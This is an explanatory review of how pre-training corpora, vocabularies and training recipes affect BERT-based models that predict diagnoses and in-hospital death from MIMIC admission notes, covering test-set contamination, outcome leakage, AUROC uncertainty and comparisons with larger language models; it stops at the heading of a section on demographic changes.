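# Pre-training data and behaviour in BERT-based clinical outcome predictors

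## The prediction task, the models, and what a shared architecture leaves free to vary

Clinical outcome prediction means using a patient's records to estimate outcomes such as which diagnoses the hospital will record, how long the stay will last, and whether the patient will die. Much of the evidence is in free text written by doctors and nurses, and since 2019 researchers have often used BERT, a type of language model, to process it. Training a BERT model takes two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a large body of unlabelled text, called the corpus. In fine-tuning, researchers train it further on labelled examples of one task, such as hospital notes marked with whether the patient died.

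Few research groups pre-train a model themselves. Most download a checkpoint, which is a set of model weights saved from someone else's pre-training, and fine-tune it. Some checkpoints were pre-trained on general English, others on biomedical articles or hospital notes. Many share one architecture, so they are easy to swap and compare.

van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2022), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, made such a comparison. They fine-tuned three checkpoints on the same hospital notes and reported similar accuracy for all three. When they changed the age, gender or ethnicity in a note, however, the three models' predictions shifted in quite different ways. They called this surprising, since the models have the same architecture and fine-tuning data and "only differ in their pre-training". But pre-training is a bundle of choices, and the text is one item in it. To judge whether the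 text explains the differences, one has to know what else the bundle contains.

### How BERT works

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Google's model of the same name. The model is a transformer, a neural network that represents each part of a text using every other part, both before and after it. All the models below are the size of BERT Base, which has 12 layers and about 110 million weights and is small compared with current language models.

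A tokenizer first splits the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. Common words have their own entries, and rarer words are split into several pieces. Which words count as common depends on the text used to build the vocabulary. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2021) shows that BERT's general-English vocabulary contains "diabetes" and "insulin" whole, but splits "hypertension" in two and "naloxone", a common drug, into "na", "lo", "xon" and "e". A vocabulary built from PubMed, the database of biomedical abstracts, contains all four words whole.

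The model turns each piece into a vector of 768 numbers and updates the vectors layer by layer. It accepts at most 512 pieces at once, so any beyond that must be cut or processed in a second pass.

Pre-training consists of two exercises, neither of which needs human labels. The first is masked-word prediction. The training program picks 15% of the pieces at random, and the model has to predict the originals from the context. The program replaces 80% of the chosen pieces with a blank marker and 10% with a random piece, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. In Devlin and colleagues' example, "hairy" in "my dog is hairy" is replaced with a blank or with "apple". This exercise is also the obvious way for a model to learn associations about patients from its corpus. If the blank replaces the patient's gender in a sentence about prostate cancer, a model that links the disease with men will predict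 the missing word better.

The second exercise is next-sentence prediction. The model receives two stretches of text and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source. In half the pairs, the second stretch comes from elsewhere in the corpus. The model bases its prediction on the vector of a special marker at the start of the input. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on both exercises for a million steps of 256 sequences each, about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words of English Wikipedia and BooksCorpus.

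Fine-tuning adds a single classification layer on top of that start-marker vector and then trains all the weights, old and new, on the labelled task. For a yes-or-no outcome, *ClinicalBERT* (Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath, 2020) gives the predicted probability as P = σ(W·h), where h is the start-marker vector, W holds the new weights, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. For a task with 1,266 possible diagnoses, W has 1,266 rows of 768 numbers, or about 970,000 new weights, less than 1% of the model. All the other weights start at their pre-trained values, and Devlin and colleagues recommend only two to four passes over the labelled data, so traces of pre-training could plausibly survive. Two fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint still end with different weights, because the new layer starts from random numbers and the examples arrive in random order. The random seed, a number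 that fixes these chance elements, can therefore vary between models too.

### The admission-note task

The 2022 study took its task from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. In *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021), van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues set out to predict outcomes at the moment a patient arrives. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from the intensive care unit of one Boston hospital, covering 2001 to 2012. Because public admission notes are scarce, they made their own from discharge summaries, which doctors complete at the end of a stay. They kept only the sections whose content a doctor would know on arrival: chief complaint, present illness, medical history, medications on admission, allergies, physical examination, family history and social history. They left out newborns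 and duplicates, and removed phrases that revealed the outcome, such as "patient deceased".

The result is 48,745 admission notes averaging 396 words. *Data Drift in Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes* (Grundmann, Papaioannou et al., 2024) reproduces a typical note, altered for anonymity, from the successor database MIMIC-IV, which covers 2008 to 2019. A "58yo woman" with high blood pressure and an irregular heartbeat arrives with headache and chest pain. Her husband describes how she lost consciousness two days earlier. A list of drugs and some vital signs follow. Most such notes, like this one, give age and gender in the opening words, and this regularity makes it possible to change them automatically.

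van Aken and colleagues divided the notes 70/10/20 into training, validation and test sets. They split by patient, so that nobody's notes fall on both sides. The test set holds 9,829 notes. Of their four prediction targets, two carried over into the 2022 study:

- **Diagnoses.** The labels are codes from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9), cut to three digits, which leaves 1,266 codes. A training note carries 11 of them on average. A few codes are very common and most are rare. Only 1,201 of the 1,266 occur in the training set at all, and 1,031 in the test set.
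- **Death in hospital.** This is a yes-or-no label. The patient died in 5,136 cases, or 10.5%.

Note length varies widely, with a standard deviation of 233 words, and medical words often take several pieces each. A fair share of notes must therefore exceed the 512-piece limit, and van Aken and colleagues cut them off there. How much of a long note remains depends on the vocabulary. Across 13 biomedical datasets, Gu and colleagues found that their PubMed vocabulary needed 15% to 28% fewer pieces than BERT's for the same text. Those datasets come from research abstracts, and the reduction may differ for hospital notes because of their abbreviations. Still, two models with different vocabularies probably receive slightly different input from the same long note.

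The 2021 paper also introduced a fine-tuning variant called ICD+, which enlarges the set of labels. For a patient with code 403.0, malignant hypertensive renal disease, ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to predict one label for this condition, 403. ICD+ teaches it to predict nine: 403, 403.0, and the words "malignant", "hypertensive", "renal", "disease", "hypertension", "circulatory" and "system", which come from the descriptions of the code and its parent groups. The extra labels let the model connect related codes that share words. Scoring still uses only the three-digit codes. Because ICD+ changes fine-tuning, comparing a model that used it with one that did not doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

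### How the studies score accuracy

When about one patient in ten dies, a model that always predicts survival is right 89.5% of the time but useless. These studies therefore measure performance with AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the alarm threshold varies. Equivalently, it is the probability that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%.

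Suppose two patients died, with predicted risks of 0.6 and 0.3, and three survived, with predicted risks of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. They form six pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The patient with a risk of 0.6 ranks above all three survivors, and the patient with a risk of 0.3 ranks above two, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 83%. A model that gave every patient half those risks would predict half as many deaths but have the same AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

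For diagnoses, the studies compute one AUROC per code and report the macro-average, the unweighted mean over codes. If a model scores 90% on a code with thousands of cases and 70% on a code with ten, the macro-average of the two is 80%. Rare codes therefore count as much as common ones, even though a handful of patients determines each rare code's score. AUROC is undefined for a code with no positive cases in the test set, so the average can include at most 1,031 of the 1,266 codes.

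### The family of models

Seven checkpoints recur in this literature, and most descend from BERT Base. *BioBERT* (2019) describes a model that starts from BERT's weights and continues pre-training on biomedical articles. Huang and colleagues then trained a model on hospital notes and called it ClinicalBERT. At about the same time, *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) introduced another model trained on hospital notes, also called ClinicalBERT, and a version trained only on discharge summaries. Later papers call that version DischargeBERT when it starts from BioBERT. In 2021, van Aken and colleagues introduced their own model, CORe (Clinical Outcome Representations). PubMedBERT, by Gu and colleagues, does not descend from the other models because it was pre-trained from scratch.

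| Model | Starting weights | Corpus | Vocabulary | Training objective | MIMIC-III notes in pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | Random | English Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, 3.3 billion words | General English | Masked words, next sentence | None |
| BioBERT | BERT Base | PubMed abstracts, full-text articles or both, depending on version | BERT's | Masked words, next sentence | None |
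| ClinicalBERT (Huang) | BERT Base | MIMIC-III notes in lower case | BERT's | Masked words, next sentence | Yes; overlap with the test notes unclear |
| ClinicalBERT (Alsentzer) | BERT Base or BioBERT | MIMIC-III notes of all types, about 2 million | BERT's | BERT's standard procedure | Yes, test patients included |
| DischargeBERT | BioBERT | All MIMIC-III discharge summaries | BERT's | BERT's standard procedure | Yes, test patients included |
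| CORe | BioBERT | 42,498 patient notes and 13,434 medical articles or sections | BERT's, by way of BioBERT | Matching admission text to outcome text | Yes, training set only |
| PubMedBERT | Random | PubMed abstracts, 3.2 billion words; another version adds full-text articles | PubMed, lower case | Masked whole words, next sentence | None |

Several cells hide a problem, because papers that use a checkpoint do not always describe it as its makers do.

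PubMedBERT matters most here because its predictions changed the most in response to gender and ethnicity in the 2022 study. Gu and colleagues trained their standard version on abstracts only. Another version adds full-text articles, for a total of 16.8 billion words, about five times as many as in the abstracts alone. In 2022, van Aken and colleagues wrote that PubMedBERT uses "PubMed articles and abstracts", which fits the larger version. Two years later, Grundmann and colleagues, from the same Berlin group, described 14 million abstracts, which fits the standard one. Neither paper names the checkpoint, which makes it harder to judge the effect of the corpus. The two studies may have used different models, or the 2022 wording may just be loose.

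The name BioBERT is similarly ambiguous. The developers' release notes (copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms) list three versions, trained on PubMed abstracts, full-text articles, or both, and a later version 1.1 trained for a million steps on PubMed. The developers ask users to state which version they used. Gu and colleagues report using version 1.1. The Berlin papers describe BioBERT as trained on abstracts and full texts but give no version number.

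Van Aken and colleagues describe the pre-training corpus of Huang and colleagues' ClinicalBERT as 100,000 random clinical notes. In their own appendix, however, Huang and colleagues write that they used the discharge summaries from four fifths of all admissions, and they give 100,000 as a number of training steps. The discrepancy affects how far one can trust the model's test scores. A random 100,000 notes would be about 5% of the database and overlap little with the 2021 test set, whereas four fifths of the discharge summaries would include most of that test set, because Huang and colleagues drew their held-out groups for a different task, before the 70/10/20 split existed.

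Alsentzer and colleagues did not remove the notes behind their own test tasks from DischargeBERT's pre-training corpus. They argued that the harm was negligible because those tasks used only a small part of MIMIC. That argument does not apply to admission notes, because every test note is an excerpt from a discharge summary in the corpus, and the corpus also contains the rest of the summary, including the patient's outcome. For this reason, van Aken and colleagues printed DischargeBERT's scores in italics in 2021, and they built CORe on BioBERT partly to avoid the problem.

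### Differences other than the text

The 2022 study compared three models with the same architecture, BioBERT, CORe and PubMedBERT, to investigate "the impact of pre-training data". The table does not support attributing the differences between the models to pre-training data alone.

PubMedBERT and BioBERT both learned from biomedical literature, and their corpora may differ less than anything else in the bundle. PubMedBERT started from random weights, while BioBERT started from weights already fitted to Wikipedia and books. They also have different vocabularies, so they can split the same note into different numbers of pieces. PubMedBERT ignores capital letters, although Gu and colleagues saw little effect of that in preliminary tests. The masking differs too. BERT's original procedure may hide "xon" and leave the rest of "naloxone" visible, which makes the gap easy to fill. PubMedBERT's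 training hides all the pieces of a word together, so the model has to rely on the surrounding sentence.

CORe differs from BioBERT in both its training text and its training task. For each document, van Aken and colleagues took a snippet of 30 to 50 tokens from the admission sections and another from the sections about the outcome. Half the time, they replaced the second snippet with one from another document. The model had to predict whether the two snippets came from the same patient, a variant of next-sentence prediction. Grundmann and colleagues add that CORe was also trained to predict masked words, which the 2021 description of the objective does not mention. Of the roughly 56,000 documents, 32,721 were discharge summaries of patients in the fine-tuning set, so CORe had already processed those patients' records, including their outcomes, before fine-tuning. If CORe responds to age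 differently from BioBERT, the cause could be the hospital text, the matching task, or the repeated exposure to the same patients.

The amount of training also varies. Alsentzer and colleagues trained for 150,000 steps on batches of 32 short sequences, or 4.8 million sequences in total, while BERT's own pre-training used 256 million. A clinical model of this kind therefore gets most of its training from the original BERT or BioBERT pre-training and little from hospital text. If it behaves much like the model it started from, that may only be because it was trained so briefly on the new text.

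Alsentzer and colleagues' models come closest to allowing a controlled comparison. Two of them start from BioBERT and were trained the same way, one on notes of all types and the other on discharge summaries alone, so they differ only in training text. Another two were trained on identical notes but start from different models, one from BERT Base and the other from BioBERT. Comparing them isolates the effect of the starting weights, which includes the effect of the earlier corpus. The 2021 admission-note comparison included only one of these four models.

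Fine-tuning can also differ. In 2021, van Aken and colleagues used random search to choose learning rates, dropout and other settings. The 2022 paper lists the same fixed settings for all three models. Sharing settings treats the models equally, but the settings can suit one checkpoint better than another.

### The corpus effect

The term corpus effect stands here for the average change in a model's accuracy or behaviour when only the pre-training text changes. In symbols, let Q be some measured property of a fine-tuned model, *r* the recipe (starting weights, vocabulary, objective, amount of training, fine-tuning data and settings) and *s* the random seed. The effect of replacing corpus A with corpus B is then

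Effect(A → B) = average over *s* of [ Q(B, *r*, *s*) − Q(A, *r*, *s*) ].

The training procedure is the same on both sides of the comparison. Results are averaged over runs with different random seeds because the seeds alone can cause a difference between two runs, which can look like an effect of the pre-training text.

The recipe includes the vocabulary, even though a vocabulary is derived from text, because a developer can pair any vocabulary with any corpus. The vocabulary also affects the model differently from the corpus, by determining how words are split and how much text fits before the cut at 512 pieces. Starting weights also come from an earlier corpus, but in continued pre-training "the corpus" means only the new text, and whatever BERT learned from Wikipedia counts as part of the starting point.

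Q can measure either accuracy or behaviour. For accuracy, it is AUROC on the unaltered test notes, or its macro-average over codes. For behaviour, it is the size of the model's response to a change in the notes. The 2022 study measured this by writing "man" and then "woman" in each of the 9,829 test notes, with matching pronouns and everything else unchanged, and calculating how much the average predicted probability changed. This measurement did not use the true labels.

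The pre-training corpus may affect a model's AUROC without affecting its behaviour, or the reverse. A clinical note usually contains the same information more than once. For example, a patient's age is stated as a number and also suggested by the list of chronic diseases and drugs. One model may rely on the number and another on the drug list, and both can rank patients equally well because the two clues agree in real notes. Changing only the number would change only the first model's prediction. AUROC does not measure this difference because it is calculated on unaltered notes. Behaviour also has no simple scale from better to worse. Age is a real risk factor for death, so ignoring it does not in itself make a model fairer or safer, and van Aken and colleagues concede that their results are hard to classify as correct or false.

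Two questions remain, and they may have different answers. The first is whether changing only the pre-training text alters AUROC on admission notes more than changing the seed does. The second is whether it alters the model's response to a patient's age, gender or ethnicity more than changing the seed does, and as much as changing the vocabulary, starting weights, objective or fine-tuning settings does. Either answer will hold only for a particular training recipe. Hospital notes may strongly affect a model trained on them from scratch, but have hardly any effect on one trained at length on Wikipedia and then on a few million short sequences from the notes.

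## Accuracy of differently pre-trained models on the same admission notes

Researchers have published scores for six BERT models on the MIMIC-III admission notes. Van Aken and colleagues fine-tuned five of them in 2021, and the 2022 study added PubMedBERT. The table shows AUROC in per cent, which for diagnoses is macro-averaged over codes. The first row is a much simpler classifier that ignores word order and uses only the most distinctive words in each note.

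| Model | Diagnoses | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 75.87 | 79.15 |
| BERT Base | 82.08 | 81.13 |
| ClinicalBERT (Huang) | 81.99 | 82.20 |
| BioBERT | 82.81 (83.17 with ICD+) | 82.55 |
| DischargeBERT | 82.86 | 84.51 |
| CORe | 83.39 (83.54 with ICD+) | 84.04 |
| PubMedBERT | 83.75 | 84.28 |

The six BERT models' scores span 1.8 points on diagnoses and 3.4 points on mortality. BERT Base, which was not pre-trained on a medical corpus, beats the bag of words by 6.2 points on diagnoses, about four fifths of the best model's lead, but by only 2.0 points on mortality. The choice of checkpoint therefore seems to matter more for predicting death than for predicting diagnoses, although the mortality scores have more serious measurement problems.

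A model can raise its diagnosis score by recognising disease names in the admission text. Most of the diseases that coders recorded are already named there, usually because they are chronic. Van Aken and colleagues found that CORe scored 87.10 on diagnoses that the note mentions and 82.35 on those it doesn't. The labels are also incomplete. Doctors reviewed 20 notes and found that 60% lacked a code that the text supported, and 85% had predictions that were counted as errors but were medically reasonable. A half-point difference between two models may therefore reflect how well each has learned the way coders assign codes.

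CORe scores 0.58 points higher than BioBERT when neither uses ICD+ and 0.37 points higher when both do. Each result in the table is a single score without an error bar.

### Test notes in the pre-training corpus

DischargeBERT, which was pre-trained on text that included the test patients' full discharge summaries, has the highest score for predicting mortality. Filling in hidden words in a summary that ends with the patient's death could teach the model to connect that patient's history with death. Van Aken and colleagues thought this exposure probably raised the score.

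Nobody has measured how much prior exposure to test patients' notes affects DischargeBERT's scores. DischargeBERT, which was built from BioBERT, scores 1.96 points higher than BioBERT on mortality and 0.05 higher on diagnoses. If the gain came only from memorised discharge summaries, diagnosis scores would be expected to rise too, since the summaries normally list diagnoses. Huang and colleagues' ClinicalBERT shows the same pattern against BERT Base, the model it was built from, scoring 1.07 points higher on mortality and 0.09 lower on diagnoses. Hospital notes may contain information about mortality that research articles lack. But ClinicalBERT may also have been pre-trained on notes from many of the test patients, so these comparisons can't separate useful knowledge from the effect of exposure.

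Ruan, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap on other MIMIC-III notes. In *Towards accurate and reliable ICU outcome prediction*, they predicted death from the nursing, physician and radiology notes of the first 24 hours. They froze the BERT weights and trained only a small network on top, five times with different seeds. BERT scored 67.8, BioBERT 67.0, and Alsentzer and colleagues' ClinicalBERT 72.4, with standard errors below 0.2. Chance in training can't explain a gap of about five points, but earlier exposure to the notes might, because this ClinicalBERT had trained on MIMIC-III notes of all types.

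The gap between frozen models is also weak evidence of how they would compare after ordinary fine-tuning, which can make up for much of what they did not learn in pre-training. The web page *Benchmark Results*, which compares language models on MIMIC notes, reports a mortality AUROC for BERT of 70.0 with frozen weights and 81.0 after fine-tuning, though each figure has a standard deviation of five to seven points. When Ruan and colleagues simply joined the text to laboratory values and other structured data, the three text models scored nearly the same, at 84.0, 83.6 and 84.0.

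### The comparison on MIMIC-IV

Testing whether pre-training on hospital text helps with notes the models haven't seen requires later notes. *Revisiting Clinical Outcome Prediction for MIMIC-IV* (Röhr, Figueroa and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the tasks on the newer database, with 59,056 admission notes from intensive care and 269,573 from the emergency department. For diagnoses and procedures, it kept only the notes with codes from ICD-10, the tenth revision of the classification. Grundmann and colleagues date those codes in MIMIC-IV to 2013 and later, while MIMIC-III ends in 2012, so on these two tasks DischargeBERT and its relatives had no advantage from having already seen the notes.

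Röhr's group also added a patient routing task, in which the model predicts the first hospital unit a patient moves to from the emergency department. Length of stay now counts only days in intensive care. All figures are AUROC in per cent.

| Model | Routing, emergency | Diagnoses, emergency | Procedures, emergency | Diagnoses, intensive care | Procedures, intensive care | Length of stay, intensive care |
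|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 93.83 | 85.86 | 92.87 | 78.71 | 86.32 | 70.89 |
| CORe | 93.85 | 85.46 | 93.57 | 78.06 | 85.38 | 71.39 |
| DischargeBERT | 93.87 | 84.83 | 92.93 | 77.76 | 85.25 | 70.00 |
| ClinicalBERT (Alsentzer) | 93.85 | 84.73 | 93.18 | 77.02 | 84.62 | 70.18 |
| PubMedBERT | 94.28 | 86.86 | 93.64 | 79.70 | 87.21 | 71.82 |

PubMedBERT scores highest in every column. On diagnoses, all three models whose pre-training included MIMIC-III text score below BioBERT, by 0.4 to 1.1 points in the emergency department and 0.7 to 1.7 in intensive care. Röhr and colleagues concluded that pre-training on MIMIC brings no benefit and that PubMedBERT's medical vocabulary matters far more.

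The first half of that conclusion holds for diagnoses but is too broad for the rest of the table. On emergency procedures, all three MIMIC-trained models beat BioBERT, with CORe ahead by 0.7 points. CORe also beats BioBERT by half a point on length of stay. Even on intensive-care diagnoses, CORe's deficit disappears under the study's other measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to how many of a model's positive predictions are right. CORe scores 13.05 on this measure and BioBERT 13.02, though PubMedBERT is still well ahead at 15.55.

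Röhr's group searched for the best learning rate and warm-up length for each task using only PubMedBERT, then applied those settings to all five models. This favoured PubMedBERT and may explain some of its lead. It is a weaker explanation for the order of the other models, because BioBERT and DischargeBERT both ran on settings chosen for PubMedBERT, although these may by chance have suited one better than the other. When van Aken and colleagues tuned the models in 2021, DischargeBERT matched BioBERT on diagnoses. But DischargeBERT's pre-training corpus then included the test notes, which could have hidden a real deficit of about a point.

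A change in de-identification may also have reduced the accuracy of the MIMIC-trained models. MIMIC-III replaces details such as names and dates with bracketed tags that describe what was removed, whereas MIMIC-IV replaces them all with three underscores. In the sample note that Röhr and colleagues print, even the patient's age is blanked out. Models with extra pre-training on MIMIC-III had learned to use tags that do not appear in MIMIC-IV.

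Grundmann and colleagues provide a partial check on whether pre-training on tagged text made CORe depend on the tags. They fine-tuned CORe and PubMedBERT, which had no hospital notes in its pre-training, on MIMIC-III. They then located many of the original test notes in MIMIC-IV and scored both models on the new versions. CORe's diagnosis score fell from 83.05 to 81.06, and PubMedBERT's from 83.61 to 81.56. If pre-training had made CORe depend on the tags, its score should have fallen more than PubMedBERT's, but it fell about as much. The check is rough because both models were fine-tuned on tagged text, the matched set has no notes from before 2008, and its admissions carry more codes (13.2 on average instead of 11.3). On procedures, both models scored higher on the new versions than on the old test set.

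The MIMIC-IV results are decent evidence that a modest amount of extra pre-training on one hospital's older notes doesn't improve diagnosis prediction at that hospital. They are weaker evidence about why PubMedBERT performs better. Röhr and colleagues credit its more compact vocabulary, since the average MIMIC-IV note exceeds the 512-piece limit. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and PubMedBERT also truncates notes. *CliniBench* (Grundmann, Frick and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 625 to 688 pieces per note across four subsets of MIMIC-IV, using PubMedBERT's own tokenizer.

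### Notes that reveal the death

The MIMIC-IV table has no mortality column because Röhr and colleagues dropped mortality prediction. The notes come from discharge summaries, so even a section on the patient's history can mention the death. Röhr's group applied a phrase filter like the one from 2021, trained PubMedBERT on the filtered notes and got extremely high scores. They then found notes that still revealed the death through words such as "passed" and "cessation". They could not guarantee that any list of phrases would catch every case.

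This puts the older mortality scores in doubt, since they depend on the same kind of filter. Suppose a share *f* of the patients who died have a giveaway in their notes, and the model ranks all of these patients above every survivor. If its AUROC on the remaining deaths is A, its overall AUROC is *f* + (1 − *f*)A. With A at 83.2% and *f* at 5%, or about 51 notes in the MIMIC-III test set, the result is 84.0%. Two models that predict death equally well from signs of illness could therefore differ by 0.8 points because only one of them uses the giveaways.

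Such a difference could even depend on the pre-training text. "Passed" has many meanings in general English, and a model pre-trained on hospital notes may recognise the relevant one sooner. The pre-training text would then explain the higher AUROC, but the improvement would be unrelated to prognosis.

The problem may be smaller in MIMIC-III, where the published scores are between 81 and 85, which is not extremely high. Grundmann and colleagues also tested CORe and PubMedBERT, both fine-tuned on MIMIC-III, on predicting mortality from MIMIC-IV's intensive-care notes, where they scored between 82.8 and 86.2. If the MIMIC-III training notes had been full of giveaways, both models would have learned to rely on them and should have done much better on notes where Röhr's group found them so useful. This evidence is indirect. A count of the giveaways left in the 9,829 test notes would settle the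 matter, but none of these papers gives one.

### The 2024 re-run

Grundmann and colleagues also repeated part of the original comparison. They fine-tuned CORe and PubMedBERT on the original training notes, tuned the settings of both, and scored them on the original test set.

| Model and task | First published score | 2024 re-run |
|---|---|---|
| CORe, diagnoses (without ICD+) | 83.39 | 83.05 |
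| PubMedBERT, diagnoses | 83.75 | 83.61 |
| CORe, death in hospital | 84.04 | 83.10 |
| PubMedBERT, death in hospital | 84.28 | 82.45 |

The diagnosis scores stayed within 0.4 points of the earlier ones, and PubMedBERT still led. The mortality scores changed more, with PubMedBERT going from 0.24 points ahead of CORe to 0.65 behind and scoring 1.83 points lower than before. Both experiments used the same test set, which leaves three possible explanations: the tuning, the random seed, or the two groups of researchers having downloaded different versions of PubMedBERT. Repeating the experiment changed PubMedBERT's mortality score by more than the 1.73 points that had separated it from BioBERT.

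Other results from the same paper show how much the scores depend on fine-tuning. ICD+ raised CORe's diagnosis score by 0.16 points and lowered PubMedBERT's by 2.65, to 80.96. On procedures, it raised PubMedBERT's score from 83.68 to 87.90, almost level with CORe's. A change that large may mean that one of the PubMedBERT runs went badly, which would be a reason for caution in comparing the models' scores.

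The output layer also affects accuracy. ProtoPatient, which Röhr and colleagues describe as PubMedBERT with a different output network, compares each note with a learned prototype for every diagnosis. In tests by Grundmann and colleagues, it scored 86.09 on the MIMIC-III diagnoses, 2.5 points above ordinary PubMedBERT and a larger gain than any change of checkpoint has produced. On the matched notes in MIMIC-IV form, however, it scored 79.43, well below the other two models.

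### How much the choice of test patients matters

Even a perfectly repeatable training procedure would leave some uncertainty, because another 9,829 patients would give another AUROC. A standard approximation for this is the Hanley-McNeil formula of 1982. For *m* patients who died, *n* who survived and an AUROC of A, the standard error SE follows from

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (*m* − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (*n* − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (*m* · *n*).

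Q₁ is the probability that two random patients who died both score higher than one random survivor, and the formula approximates it as A / (2 − A). Q₂ is the probability that one random patient who died scores higher than two random survivors, and the formula approximates it as 2A² / (1 + A).

In the test set, about 1,026 patients (10.44%) died and 8,803 survived. For A = 0.84, Q₁ is 0.724 and Q₂ is 0.767, which gives a standard error of 0.0079, or about 0.8 points, and a 95% interval of roughly 84 ± 1.5. Nearly all of the error comes from the last term, which depends on the number of deaths, so adding survivors to the test set would barely reduce it.

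If two models had been scored on separate sets of patients, the standard error of the difference between them would be 1.1 points, and the gap would need to exceed 2.2 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. The models here share their test patients, which makes the comparison more precise. A test set with many unexpected deaths lowers both scores but changes the difference between them much less. If *r* is the correlation between the two models' AUROCs across repeated draws of patients, the standard error of the difference is SE × √(2(1 − *r*)). With *r* = 0.8, it is 0.5 points, and the threshold falls to about 1 point.

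None of the BERT comparisons reports *r* or a paired interval, so 0.8 is a guess, but a recent study with a similar number of deaths suggests it is reasonable. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of death within 90 days of discharge for cancer patients in MIMIC-IV. It scored every method on the same patients, using a test set with 5,666 records and 912 deaths. The 95% intervals of the paired differences ranged from about ±0.7 to ±1.3 points.

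A one-point threshold separates the first published mortality scores into three tiers. DischargeBERT, PubMedBERT and CORe are within half a point of each other, so their order is not meaningful. BioBERT is 1.5 to 2.0 points below the top three, a large enough difference to detect in a paired comparison but not in an unpaired one. BERT Base is 2.9 to 3.4 points below them, which is large enough to detect in both. Huang's ClinicalBERT is a borderline case, at 1.1 points above BERT Base.

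However, the formula accounts only for variation from the choice of patients, not from seeds or tuning. If the 2024 scores replace the older ones, PubMedBERT is 0.1 points behind BioBERT and CORe is 0.6 points ahead of BioBERT, so the middle tier disappears. BERT Base still trails PubMedBERT by 1.3 points and CORe by 2.0. The only mortality difference with reasonable support is therefore some advantage of biomedical or clinical pre-training over general English, and even that relies on a single published run of BERT Base.

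Diagnoses need a different calculation, because the score is an average over 1,031 codes. For one code with five cases in the test set and an AUROC of 83%, the formula gives a standard error of 11 points. If all the codes were like that and their errors were independent, averaging would reduce the error to about 0.35 points. The errors aren't independent, since one patient carries many codes, so this is only a rough guide. It suggests that PubMedBERT's 1.7-point lead over BERT Base is real and that CORe's 0.6-point lead over BioBERT is uncertain.

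PubMedBERT's lead over BioBERT on diagnoses is the most repeatable difference between the models. It was 0.9 points in the first MIMIC-III results, 0.8 with the re-run, and 1.0 in both parts of MIMIC-IV. Both models were trained on PubMed text, so the subject matter of the corpus is unlikely to be the cause. Vocabulary, training from scratch and whole-word masking are more likely explanations.

### Larger models on the same notes

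BERT-sized models no longer have the best scores on the mortality task. In *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025) fine-tuned seven larger language models on the MIMIC-III admission notes. Their test set is almost the same as the original, with 9,773 notes and 1,020 deaths. Their training set has 7,027 notes, about a fifth of what the BERT models were trained on, because they kept all the deaths but only an equal number of survivors.

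| Model | Type | AUROC, death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | General | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | General | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 87.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | General | 87.0 |
| MediPhi | Medical version of Phi | 86.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | General | 86.8 |
| MedGemma-4B | Medical version of Gemma | 86.6 |

The smallest of these models has about five times as many weights as BERT Base and scores half a point higher than DischargeBERT, a difference within sampling error. Qwen3-8B is clearly better than DischargeBERT, scoring 2.9 points higher. Possible reasons are its size and the much longer inputs these models accept, which may have let them read the parts of long notes that BERT models never receive.

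The medical versions did no better than the general ones. MediPhi scored 0.4 points below Phi-3.5-mini and MedGemma 0.2 below Gemma, both too little to count as differences. BERT Base, by contrast, did worse than the biomedical BERT models on this task, so medical pre-training may help less as general models grow and train on more medical text. Two pairs of models can't establish that, particularly as the medical versions differ from the models they were built on in more than training data.

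K and colleagues mainly wanted to make the predictions easier to inspect. Their additive variant scores each section of the note separately and averages the results, which lowers AUROC by 0.6 to 1.6 points. With Qwen3-8B, the two most influential sections were the present illness and the allergies. A list of allergies has no obvious bearing on whether a patient will die, so the section may contain some other clue. Reading the highest-scoring allergy sections would be an easy way to check for any remaining text that gives away the outcome.

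How well larger models predict diagnoses compared with BERT-based encoders depends on whether the larger models are trained on the task. *CliniBench* (Grundmann et al.) compared three fine-tuned encoders, including PubMedBERT, with 12 open models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2 families that were prompted but not fine-tuned. The encoders consistently predicted MIMIC-IV diagnoses better, although adding examples of similar patients to the prompt helped the larger models.

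Some newer models now outscore encoders. *MERLIN-DDx* (Frick, Fast and colleagues, 2026) used 10,400 MIMIC-IV admissions and scored models by macro-F1, which combines, for each code, the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, then averages over codes. These scores can't be compared with AUROC. The best encoder scored 8.2. Without any training on the task, the medical model MedGemma-27B scored 7.6, Qwen3-14B 11.2 and Qwen3-32B 13.1. Fine-tuning on the codes alone raised Qwen3-14B's score to 14.5, and adding step-by-step diagnostic reasoning to the training examples raised it to 18.2. Size alone did not determine performance, as Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned on the codes alone, scored 3.5, less than half the score of an encoder with a quarter of its weights.

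Exposure to test notes is harder to rule out for these models than for BERT, because their developers rarely publish the full training text. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of emergency diagnoses, compares GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and other models with a fine-tuned ClinicalBERT. It also tests whether the larger models can reproduce MIMIC-derived text word for word.

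## How the models respond when a patient's age, gender or ethnicity is changed

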